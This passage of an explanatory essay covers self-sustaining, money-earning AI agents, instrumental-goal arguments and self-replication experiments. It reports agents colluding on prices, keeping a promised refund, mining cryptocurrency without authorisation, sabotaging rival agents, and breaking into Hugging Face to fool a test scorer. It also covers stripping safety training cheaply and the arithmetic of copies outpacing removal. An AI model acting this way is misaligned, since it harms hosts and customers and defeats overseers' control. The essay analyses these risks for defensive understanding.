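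Income adds another loop, which is closer to the one in the escalation argument. Better models bring in more revenue, which an AI company spends on more computing to train the next model. In principle, this could accelerate AI progress even if AI did none of the research. On the figures above, each additional point on the index takes about a sixth more computing for training, so if computing were the company's only expense, its revenue would have to rise by at least a sixth per point. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of their spending. A self-sustaining agent would have to pay for everything out of its own profits or find investors too.

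Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will advance. In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

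Such a system would come close to the machine that Good imagined. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that even fully automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each new discovery could be harder than the last. If an explosion began inside a company, a self-sustaining agent would probably only be a customer, using whichever models the company decided to sell.

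## Would an agent built to make money harm people?

An agent built to make money would probably harm people at times. In tests over the past year, AI agents have fixed prices, sabotaged one another and broken into a real company's computers. In most cases they were trying to finish a task, and the harmful act helped or seemed to help. There is no sign that any of them set out to hurt people.

### How a harmless aim can lead to harm

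Some goals help with almost any purpose, and researchers call them instrumental goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument that AI systems would pursue such goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to get more, even by breaking into other machines. These goals follow from the aim of winning at chess without anyone programming them in, provided the robot is good enough at working out what would help.

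In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, even a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. He also argued that machines with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. Such a machine could be dangerous without being hostile, because it could use things people own or because people might try to stop it.

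The argument needs fewer steps for a self-sustaining agent. Omohundro had to explain why a chess robot would seek resources and try to survive, but Conway Research's Automaton starts with both goals, because its central rule is that it stops existing if it cannot pay. The goal of making money also has no natural end, because even an agent that only aims to keep running can always make bankruptcy a little less likely by saving more.

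However, an instrumental goal only matters if the agent can act on it. StorJ would have benefited from extra money as much as any modern agent, but its code gave it no way to steal. An agent built on a language model chooses its own methods, so it might find a way to steal.

### Objections to the argument

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, objected in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans want to survive and gain status because evolution favoured ancestors who did. Machines did not evolve this way, so they would lack these desires unless somebody built them in.

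The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is dead, so it has a reason to survive even without a survival instinct. LeCun answered that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. That is a good answer for a robot with one errand, but a self-sustaining agent never finishes its work. The point about evolution is also less comforting for agents that multiply, because the copies that are best at surviving will leave the most descendants.

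In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's claim, asking which choices a rational agent would tend to make if its desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards keeping its desires unchanged, leaving less to chance and having more options later, but no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that this gave at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. But the designers of a self-sustaining agent deliberately give it a desire for which money is obviously useful, so his result is more reassuring about AI in general than about this kind of agent.

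An agent could also pursue money and still behave well. Most companies try to make money, and they mainly do it by selling things people want, partly because theft and fraud are risky. Bostrom accepted that circumstances could make good conduct the best way for a machine to reach its goal. He worried that the machine would stop behaving well when those circumstances changed, for example when it could cheat undetected.

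### An owner, a fraud or an accident

The most direct way an agent could harm people is if its owner wants it to. In April 2023, somebody gave Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, the goal of destroying humanity. Vice reported that the agent, named ChaosGPT, looked up powerful nuclear weapons and posted about them on Twitter. It got no further. A criminal with a more practical plan and a better model would be much more dangerous, and OpenAI warns in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, described below, that attackers may start to use groups of autonomous agents. Unlike in the Skynet story, the wish to do harm comes from a person. But an agent that earned enough to keep itself running might continue after that person had lost interest or gone to prison.

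An agent could also drift into fraud because fraud pays better. Suppose the agent in the worked budget, which earns $240 a month and has a surplus of $25, could earn $400 by writing fake product reviews. Its surplus would rise to $185. If getting caught cost the agent its $430 in savings, fraud would still pay better on average as long as

> monthly chance of getting caught < ($185 − $25) ÷ $430, or about 37 percent

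A human fraudster also risks prison, but a program can lose only its money and accounts, unless it has an owner the police can find.

An agent at level 4 of Qu and colleagues' scale could gradually become a fraudster, without ever deciding to, through the tests it runs on its own methods. If a slightly exaggerated advertisement sells more and nobody bans the agent, the change passes the test, and a slightly bigger exaggeration may pass the next week. This kind of agent would treat people as a source of income, so it would have no reason to wage war on them as Skynet does. It needs customers to pay it and hosts to keep its computers running.

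The third possibility is that the agent does damage as a side effect, without wanting to or profiting from it. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. If the system had been a real public service, the agents could have shut everyone else out without making any decision about people.

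### Misconduct in simulated businesses

Agents have colluded on prices in simulated markets without anyone telling them to. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game in which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

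Tangermann reported in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude agents running simulated vending machines formed a price cartel. According to Andon Labs, one model also promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money.

Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and failing to pay a promised refund is a small fraud. Both brought in more money, as we would expect from the argument from instrumental goals. But the instructions strongly encouraged this kind of behavior, and the simulations had no police and no real customers to hurt. A model may also treat the simulation as a game, in which ruthless play can be acceptable.

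Claudius had the opposite fault when it ran Anthropic's real shop for profit: it gave in too easily to people who asked for discounts. So these models don't seem to be consistently good or bad. Their behavior changes with their instructions, the setting and whoever is talking to them.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The most direct example of an agent seeking money comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team was training ROME, a language model for agents, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The company's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

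The team first suspected an ordinary break-in or a badly configured server. But the alarms recurred over several training runs, so the researchers compared their times with records of the model's activity. The traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and the records showed that the model had started the actions itself. It had diverted processors from training to mining, and in one case it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the company's defences. Its tasks neither included nor required any of this.

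Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the case to the instrumental goals that safety researchers had warned about. Mining does look like an attempt to acquire resources, but an instrumental goal has to serve some further aim, and the team found that the mining did nothing for ROME's tasks. *Let It Flow* does not describe ROME spending any money or planning to. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for trying things, and the internet contains a lot of text about using powerful processors to mine cryptocurrency, so ROME may have repeated a familiar pattern without having any use for the proceeds.

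The account also comes only from the developers, who do not report how often the mining happened. It is good evidence that an agent can misuse expensive equipment without being told to, but much weaker evidence that the agent wanted to get rich.

### Agents that sabotaged one another

Anthropic's experiment on conflicting tasks shows an instrumental goal more clearly, because the harmful acts did serve the agents' tasks. In each run, the researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and asked each to translate a program on a shared machine into a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Only one translation could end up in use, so each agent kept finding its work undone. The researchers let them continue for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

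With every model tested, the agents soon interpreted interference from other agents as deliberate and began to sabotage them. Agents locked one another out of the machine, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Some of this code copied itself. An agent whose only aim was to translate a program now had a reason to disable anything that interfered, much as Omohundro predicted for his chess robot.

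The ending depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. The agents typically removed their malicious code, explained the misunderstanding and asked for a human to decide. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which version of the program ran fastest. One agent looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would favour its own language, and the losers accepted the result.

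The researchers had created the conflict deliberately, and the agents had no instructions for what to do if they met. That makes their initial confusion easier to excuse, but a human programmer would probably have checked with a supervisor before writing malware. Anthropic also says it based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused harm outside a laboratory when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.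 They eventually gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces it to a mistake in the exercises. ExploitGym's makers estimate that agents could not break into 30 to 40 percent of the target programs through the intended flaw. Many agents with an impossible exercise began looking for a way to cheat.

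OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises. But they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. About 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, partly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running the check they feared, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

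METR had a language model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, list every reason each agent gave, and sort the agents by their main reason. About 60 percent mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
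| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| A general interest in credentials or shared systems | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents with a general interest in credentials and systems fit the theory of instrumental goals well, because such access can be useful for almost anything. But METR did not check in detail how the agents were sorted. It used GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

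The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One explained why it would carry on anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few had scruples, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered the plan manipulative. METR found three to six cases in which an agent thought about alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

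Several conditions made the attack more likely. The main model involved was an unreleased research model that OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model" and ran with reduced safeguards. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI had also seen a warning. After agents caused an outage, it cleared away an earlier message board on July 6, then allowed the tests to restart the next day. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

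### Bad aims or bad instructions?

Badly designed tests explain only part of this behavior. Better exercises would have given the OpenAI agents less reason to cheat, and a sentence about the other agents might have prevented many of the fights in Anthropic's experiment. But the ExploitGym instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended flaw, and the agents understood the rule and put enormous effort into getting around it. The faulty exercises put them under pressure, but that doesn't explain why they responded by breaking into another company.

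A self-sustaining agent would face similar pressure in ordinary business. If its savings run out on Friday and no honest job will pay in time, its task is as impossible as a faulty test exercise. It would also compete with agents and people whose goals conflict with its own. A company running a test can repair a faulty exercise, but an agent without a sponsor may have nobody checking whether its task still makes sense.

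Other features of the Hugging Face incident would be much harder for such an agent to reproduce. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which could run for days, and paid for all their computing. The agent in the worked budget has $150 a month to spend on its model, while METR used about $400,000 worth of model credits just to analyse the records.

The agents' aims also seem to have been narrow and temporary. The OpenAI agents wanted to pass a test, and the Claude agents wanted to finish a translation. METR found that they rarely wrote about evading humans, as opposed to automatic checks. Some of their conduct may not reflect aims at all. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes research in which agents acted without instructions to stop people from deleting other agents. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that this didn't surprise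 him, because the models learn from human writing and humans tend to protect one another. If he is right, we shouldn't infer a plan from every suspicious act. But whether an agent had a plan makes little difference to the owner of a server it hacked.

### Safety training and open weights

Companies try to prevent such conduct with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and stay within the limits of its task. After the mining incident, Alibaba's team built practice tasks that contained temptations, such as a programming job in which altering a protected system file would be a shortcut. The team then gave ROME examples of doing the work safely. It described this as a start and called for more research.

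Newer models behave better in some ways. For example, Mythos 5 agents made truces with one another. But even the newer models started by sabotaging one another, and the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative. Its experiment does not separate the effect of safety training from other differences between the models.

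Companies also use filters, separate programs that watch for dangerous requests and block them. About 5 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI offers to the public, and the model's training alone did not stop it from taking part. OpenAI had switched off its hacking filters for the tests, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

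An open-weight model loses this second protection, because whoever runs the model decides whether to run a filter. The safety training stays in the weights at first, but more training can remove it. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this in 2023 with Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat. Using one processor and less than $200, they cut the largest version's refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1 percent. Many people can afford that, and so could a self-sustaining agent with a few months' savings.

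Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the leading commercial models refused some of the work because it involved malware, so the company used GLM, an open-weight model from China, instead, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

How much the loss of safety training matters depends on the kind of harm. An owner who wants to attack people will remove the training, so it offers hardly any protection against him. An owner who wants an honest profit has good reason to keep the training that stops an agent from damaging its own server or wasting processors he pays for. Training against fraud is less likely to last, because honesty can cost money. A version of an agent that writes fake reviews may earn more than one that refuses, and so pay for more copies, even though no owner chose to make it dishonest.

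## Could copies spread faster than people remove them?

A population of agents can persist only if the average copy makes at least one successor before somebody shuts it down, and it can grow only if the average is higher than one. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a population of AI agents has done this outside a laboratory. In tests, language models have become much better at making copies since 2025. But the tests don't show whether copies can spread faster than people remove them, because nobody was trying to remove them.

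### How long does a copy have to last?

The removal rate is the average rate at which people find running copies and shut them down. For an agent that pays its own way, going bankrupt counts as removal too. The population grows if

> copying rate > removal rate

If a copy makes another every five days on average, the copying rate is 0.2 a day. If copies last four days on average, the removal rate is 0.25 a day, and each copy leaves an average of 0.8 successors. A hundred copies would leave about 80, those 80 would leave about 64, and the population would halve about every 14 days until it died out.

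If copies last ten days instead, the removal rate is 0.1 a day and each copy leaves two successors. The population then doubles about once a week:

> doubling time = 0.693 ÷ (copying rate − removal rate) = 0.693 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 7 days

At this rate, one copy becomes about 1,100 after ten weeks, on average. But the average hides a lot of luck, and a single founder's line still dies out half the time. Copying is twice as frequent as removal here, so one time in three somebody removes the founder before it has made any copies. Two times in three there are soon two copies, and the line ends only if the descendants of both disappear. If q is the chance that one copy's line dies out, then

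> q = 1/3 + 2/3 × q²

which gives q = 1/2. (The other solution, q = 1, applies only when copying is no faster than removal.) With ten founders, the chance that all ten lines die out is less than one in 1,000, so somebody who releases an agent on many machines at once takes most of the luck out of it.

| Average life of a copy | Successors per copy | What happens on average | Chance that a single founder's line dies out |
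|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.8 | halves every 14 days | certain |
| 5 days | 1 | stays level | certain in the end |
| 6 days | 1.2 | doubles every 21 days | 83% |
| 10 days | 2 | doubles every 7 days | 50% |
| 20 days | 4 | doubles every 4.6 days | 25% |

Defenders in this example can therefore stop the spread by bringing the average life of a copy below five days, without catching every copy immediately. Slowing the copying works just as well. If a copy needed 12 days to make another instead of five, the number of copies would shrink even if each still lasted ten days on average.

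### What the arithmetic leaves out

People tend to remove copies in batches, but the example treats each removal as a separate event that is equally likely every day. A hosting company that finds one unwanted program can search its other machines for the same files, so it could remove a thousand identical copies in an afternoon. The surviving copies will be the hardest to find, so the next search may take longer.

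The example also assumes an unlimited supply of machines. Suppose instead that the supply of suitable machines is limited, and that a copy can return to a machine after somebody has cleaned it. With a ten-day life, the population stops growing when it occupies half of the machines, because half of all copying attempts then reach a machine that already has a copy. If owners repair each machine when they clean it, so that no copy can return, about 80 percent of the machines host a copy at some point before the population dies out.

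Defenders also learn to remove copies faster, but the copies multiply in the meantime. If defenders needed ten weeks to cut a copy's average life from ten days to four, they would by then face about 1,100 copies. Even at the new removal rate, getting back to a single copy would take about 20 weeks, because the number would fall at the slower rate in the first row of the table.

### Renting machines and taking them over

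An agent can rent a machine for its copy or break into one, and the two methods lead to very different numbers.

Spreading by renting is slow because the agent has to save for each copy. In the worked budget, saving took two months with good earnings and about 17 months with low earnings. The average copy would have to last at least that long to keep the population from shrinking. This may be possible, since a host has little reason to remove an agent that pays its rent.

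An agent that takes over other people's machines doesn't have to save money before it copies itself. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that such a program runs on its victims' hardware, so each further machine costs the attacker nothing. It can copy itself in hours or days. But every machine it uses has an owner who wants it gone, so it has to copy itself quickly to replace the copies that are removed. It also doesn't earn the money to run itself, so it isn't a self-sustaining agent in the strict sense, although its copies may still persist.

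Some designs mix the two. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, a program on stolen devices could sell its services on a freelancing site or use stolen accounts to run a commercial model. The online discussion *Personality self-replicators* describes copies that carry only instructions and memories and call a rented model for their reasoning. One commenter gave a 50 percent chance of seeing such a replicator by the end of the year, and expected copies to fill every available niche as soon as a few could survive, because they take so little to make. The copies would still depend on the company that runs the model, which can close their accounts.

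### Early tests of copying

In a December 2024 paper, researchers at Fudan University in China described giving two open-weight models a scaffold and telling them to copy themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Meta's model produced a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. When something got in the way, the models sometimes stopped the conflicting program or restarted the computer. But they were following instructions to make copies, and they didn't have to find, pay for or break into a machine.

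The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, broke the problem into parts more carefully in *RepliBench*, published in April 2025. Its 86 tasks, sorted into 20 groups, cover obtaining money, computing power and a model's parameters, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. When only the hardest version of each task counted, it reached that level in nine groups.

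That standard is lenient because, if the attempts are independent, a model with only about a 7 percent chance of success on each one has about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An agent in the real world may not get ten attempts, because a failed one can alert the host. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of them was a credible threat yet.

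By December 2025, two leading models had succeeded in more than 60 percent of the institute's replication tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute had not seen any model try to copy itself without being asked, and it thought an attempt would probably fail under real conditions.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research went further and tested agents on the whole process. In its paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into another computer without being told what weakness to look for, install a language model there along with a copy of its own scaffold and instructions, and start the copy.

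| Model controlling the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Opus 4.6 | 81% |

The smaller Qwen model, which is also the newer one, ran on a single data-centre processor and did better than a model more than four times its size. Attackers may therefore gain more by waiting a few months for a better small model than by finding bigger machines.

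The two commercial models copied Qwen's parameters, not their own, which their makers keep private. Opus 4.6 could start a chain of copies with a high success rate, but every later generation would be only as good at copying as the Qwen model it ran on. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports the most widely quoted result, that the success rate of leading models rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year. The rise shows how quickly hacking and programming skills have improved, but the 81 percent applies only to the first step of the chain.

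Copies could make further copies without help. In one run, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful transfer took about 50 minutes on average. At that speed, a copy could replace itself even if it lasted only about an hour, compared with the five days in the example above. The limit would be the supply of machines that are both badly protected and powerful enough to run the model.

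Palisade had put the weaknesses there on purpose, as O'Reilly, an outside expert, pointed out in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He added that malware has copied itself for decades. Copying a language model as well was new, and as far as he knew nobody had done it outside a test. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks.

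### A week in a network of 33 machines

Palisade's experiment tested short chains, while Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and other institutions, studied how far a whole population would spread. They built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor and released it in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and smart devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

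On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Machines with a graphics processor ran the model for weaker machines that could not run it themselves. This let the worm use almost any device, but defenders who cleaned a few powerful machines would also leave many others with nothing to direct them.

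The worm failed often. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that its three successive stages had success rates of about 80, 53 and 88 percent, so only about 37 percent of attempts completed all three. It had ready-made tools to help with the last stage, copying itself. These failures didn't stop the worm, because it lost little besides time when an attempt failed, and nobody in the experiment was looking for it.

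The worm spread from one machine to 16, half the network, in about five days. That is four doublings, or one roughly every 30 hours. In the last two days it gained only a few more machines, probably because it had run out of easy targets. To make the population shrink from the start, defenders would have had to find and remove copies within about 43 hours on average.

Guan and colleagues say the Toronto worm spreads more slowly than ordinary worms because it must call the model hundreds of times for each target. This gives defenders more time, although faster hardware will reduce it. Owners can stop an ordinary worm by fixing the one fault it relies on, but the Toronto worm looked for any weakness in each machine and could exploit newly published faults within hours.

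The researchers had planted the weaknesses here too. They reply that the worm relied on known, unrepaired faults and careless settings, as most real attacks do. That is a fair defence of the kind of weakness they planted, but it doesn't justify the number. Every machine could also reach every other one, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They expect that even basic steps to divide the network into separate parts would have held the worm back substantially.

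They also gave the worm no way to hide, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for, so real defenders might have caught it early. Guan and colleagues warn that a future attacker could use the same reasoning ability to avoid detection, but they didn't test how well that would work.

### Small models on cheap devices

Few household devices have a powerful graphics processor, which limits where the Toronto worm's reasoning can run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman argue that a worm might not need such a processor. They suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes, and they expect the number of copies to double within days.

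Researchers tested parts of the process in separate experiments. In one, a model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of hardware. The Russian-language article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that copies also improved by leaving their successors notes about what had worked and what had failed. This model's success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to 84 percent in later ones. Copies as well as defenders can therefore learn, so a copying rate measured in the first week may underestimate the rate in the tenth.

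In a second experiment, Zhou and Freeman connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. At that speed, a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes.

The experiment that came closest to full replication used eight simulated Android devices. An agent running on GLM-5.2 had to move from device to device and set up a working language model on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. No other open-weight model completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

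Zhou and Freeman had left a connection on each device open, with no password. They deliberately didn't test breaking in, because earlier work had already shown that small models can do it. They call their result an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) quotes the sharpest response, from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux project. He wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had set up the experiments to succeed.

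Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the strict sense. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. None of the eight copies could have done what GLM-5.2 did, and in the arithmetic above, each copy left no successors.

### Too large, too slow, too visible?

This gap between the models that can do the job and the models that fit on the devices is the best reason to doubt an immediate threat. Small models can already do many of the individual steps, but they make mistakes when combining them. Even if each step works nine times in ten, a chain of ten steps fails about two times in three. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes running a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and giving it a list of three devices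 it was allowed to control. The model then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

Zhou and Freeman reply that the gap is closing. They roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected to start worrying around the summer of 2027, which is less than a year away. But a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have only an 80 percent chance of passing a test that lacked strong security.

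Slow hardware is a separate difficulty, and dividing a model among many devices makes it worse. Suppose a copy needs 300 calls to its model to take over a new device and writes 300 tokens each time. At 0.39 tokens a second, this would take about 2.7 days. Suppose also that each TV box lasts ten days on average before its owner unplugs or resets it, and that the model needs all 15. The first box would drop out after 16 hours on average, long before the copy had taken over the new device. The copy could keep spare boxes ready, but it would have to take over many more devices for every successor.

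The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's answer to the objection about speed, which is that the network would still grow if parts of the process took days, as long as each device infected enough others. This is the condition from the beginning of this section, so the answer is correct in principle, but nobody has measured whether real devices would meet it. A model small enough to run on one device would avoid the problem of missing pieces, and TechRadar notes that some newer security cameras and video-conferencing devices have built-in chips for small models.

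Defenders could also detect copies by the size of their files. Anthropic expects them to notice several gigabytes of data arriving at a newly infected device, or unusual traffic between machines, so a worm that spreads faster would be harder to hide. This objection is strongest for large models. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a terabyte takes about 22 hours, while five gigabytes, roughly the size of a compressed eight-billion-parameter model, takes less than seven minutes. Many households download more than that in an evening, although a download of that size would be unusual for an appliance such as an oven.

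Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms and botnets (networks of hijacked devices under common control) since the early 2000s, doubts that an attacker would copy the whole model. He told Engadget that an AI botnet would more likely install on each device a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Such a program would be quick to send and hard to notice. But the devices would depend on the few machines running the model, and Bailey does not count that as full self-replication.

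AI may mainly change who adapts malware to new devices. Mirai, a botnet from 2016, already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt its code to each new kind. A model could take over that job. Internet providers fought Mirai by cutting infected customers off from all but a few safe websites, and *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* reports that this cleaned up 92 percent of infections in 14 days. The moment of isolation matters more for the spread of copies than the 14 days, because a device that can't reach other devices stops making copies even if the program is still on it.

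Several critics also suspected a sales motive. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic does stand to gain from worry about freely available models, which compete with its own. But Anthropic also states in the post the limitations that the critics rely on, and the Toronto group, which sells no models, reached a similar conclusion about small open-weight models.

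### How large could a population become?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers what might happen if capable agents escaped human control and began to earn money and buy computing power. It found no decisive barrier to their growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. The agents could make money through crime, such as business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments. If they took 5 percent of that market, they would collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

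At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, renting a data-centre processor all year costs about $17,500. An income of $200 million a year would rent about 11,000 processors, enough for the same number of agents if each needed one. A million agents would need about $17.5 billion a year. The agents would have to become a large criminal business to reach METR's lower figure and something like a large industry to reach the higher one, unless they stole most of their hardware or needed much less of it.

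METR's analysis is also based on market sizes, not an experiment. It describes what agents as capable as people might be able to do, but the agents in the worm experiments could not do a person's job.

Agents that hijack household devices could make a very large number of copies and still have little computing power between them. *Anthropic предупреждает* compares the scenario with Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices. Together, those devices have about as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips, which anyone could rent for about $80 an hour at the same assumed price. That is far too little computing power for the training run in the escalation argument, which needed 10,000 processors for seven months.

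Such a botnet could still do harm. In 2016 Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that could not reason, knocked Amazon, Twitter and other sites offline for many users by flooding a company those sites depended on with traffic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that an AI could hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year or even sooner. Two million TV boxes have enough computing power for that kind of damage, but their computing power would seriously limit a botnet's ability to become more intelligent by growing, unless the copies could also get into data centres. Anthropic's experiments did not show that they could.

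The known populations of copied programs outside laboratories are either botnets like Mirai and Kimwolf, which people built and ran, or small experiments such as Spore.fun, whose 13 descendants all died. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman's assessment from October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." An unreported population could exist, but it would have to stay small or very quiet, because each new copy that carries its own model requires another large data transfer that somebody could notice.

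## Who could cut such an agent off from outside?

A self-sustaining agent depends on at least six outside parties: the company that rents out its language model, the host that runs its machine, the issuer of its currency, the exchanges that turn this currency into ordinary money, the registrar that supplies its web address, and its customers. Any of them can cut it off, but the damage varies. An agent can keep running without a web address for a while, but it stops the moment its host switches off the machine. The damage also depends greatly on whether the agent can find a substitute before its money runs out.

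### The model company and the host

A model company can cut an agent off immediately by refusing its requests. Anthropic did this to every user of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the company received an order, on national security grounds, to keep all foreign nationals away from both models, and that it complied by disabling them for everyone. Fable 5 had come out three days earlier. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error, and developers' requests to it stopped working.

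An agent that relied on Fable 5 would have stopped in the middle of a job. It could have switched to Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect, but judging by the Remote Labor Index, it would have earned about half as much per attempt.

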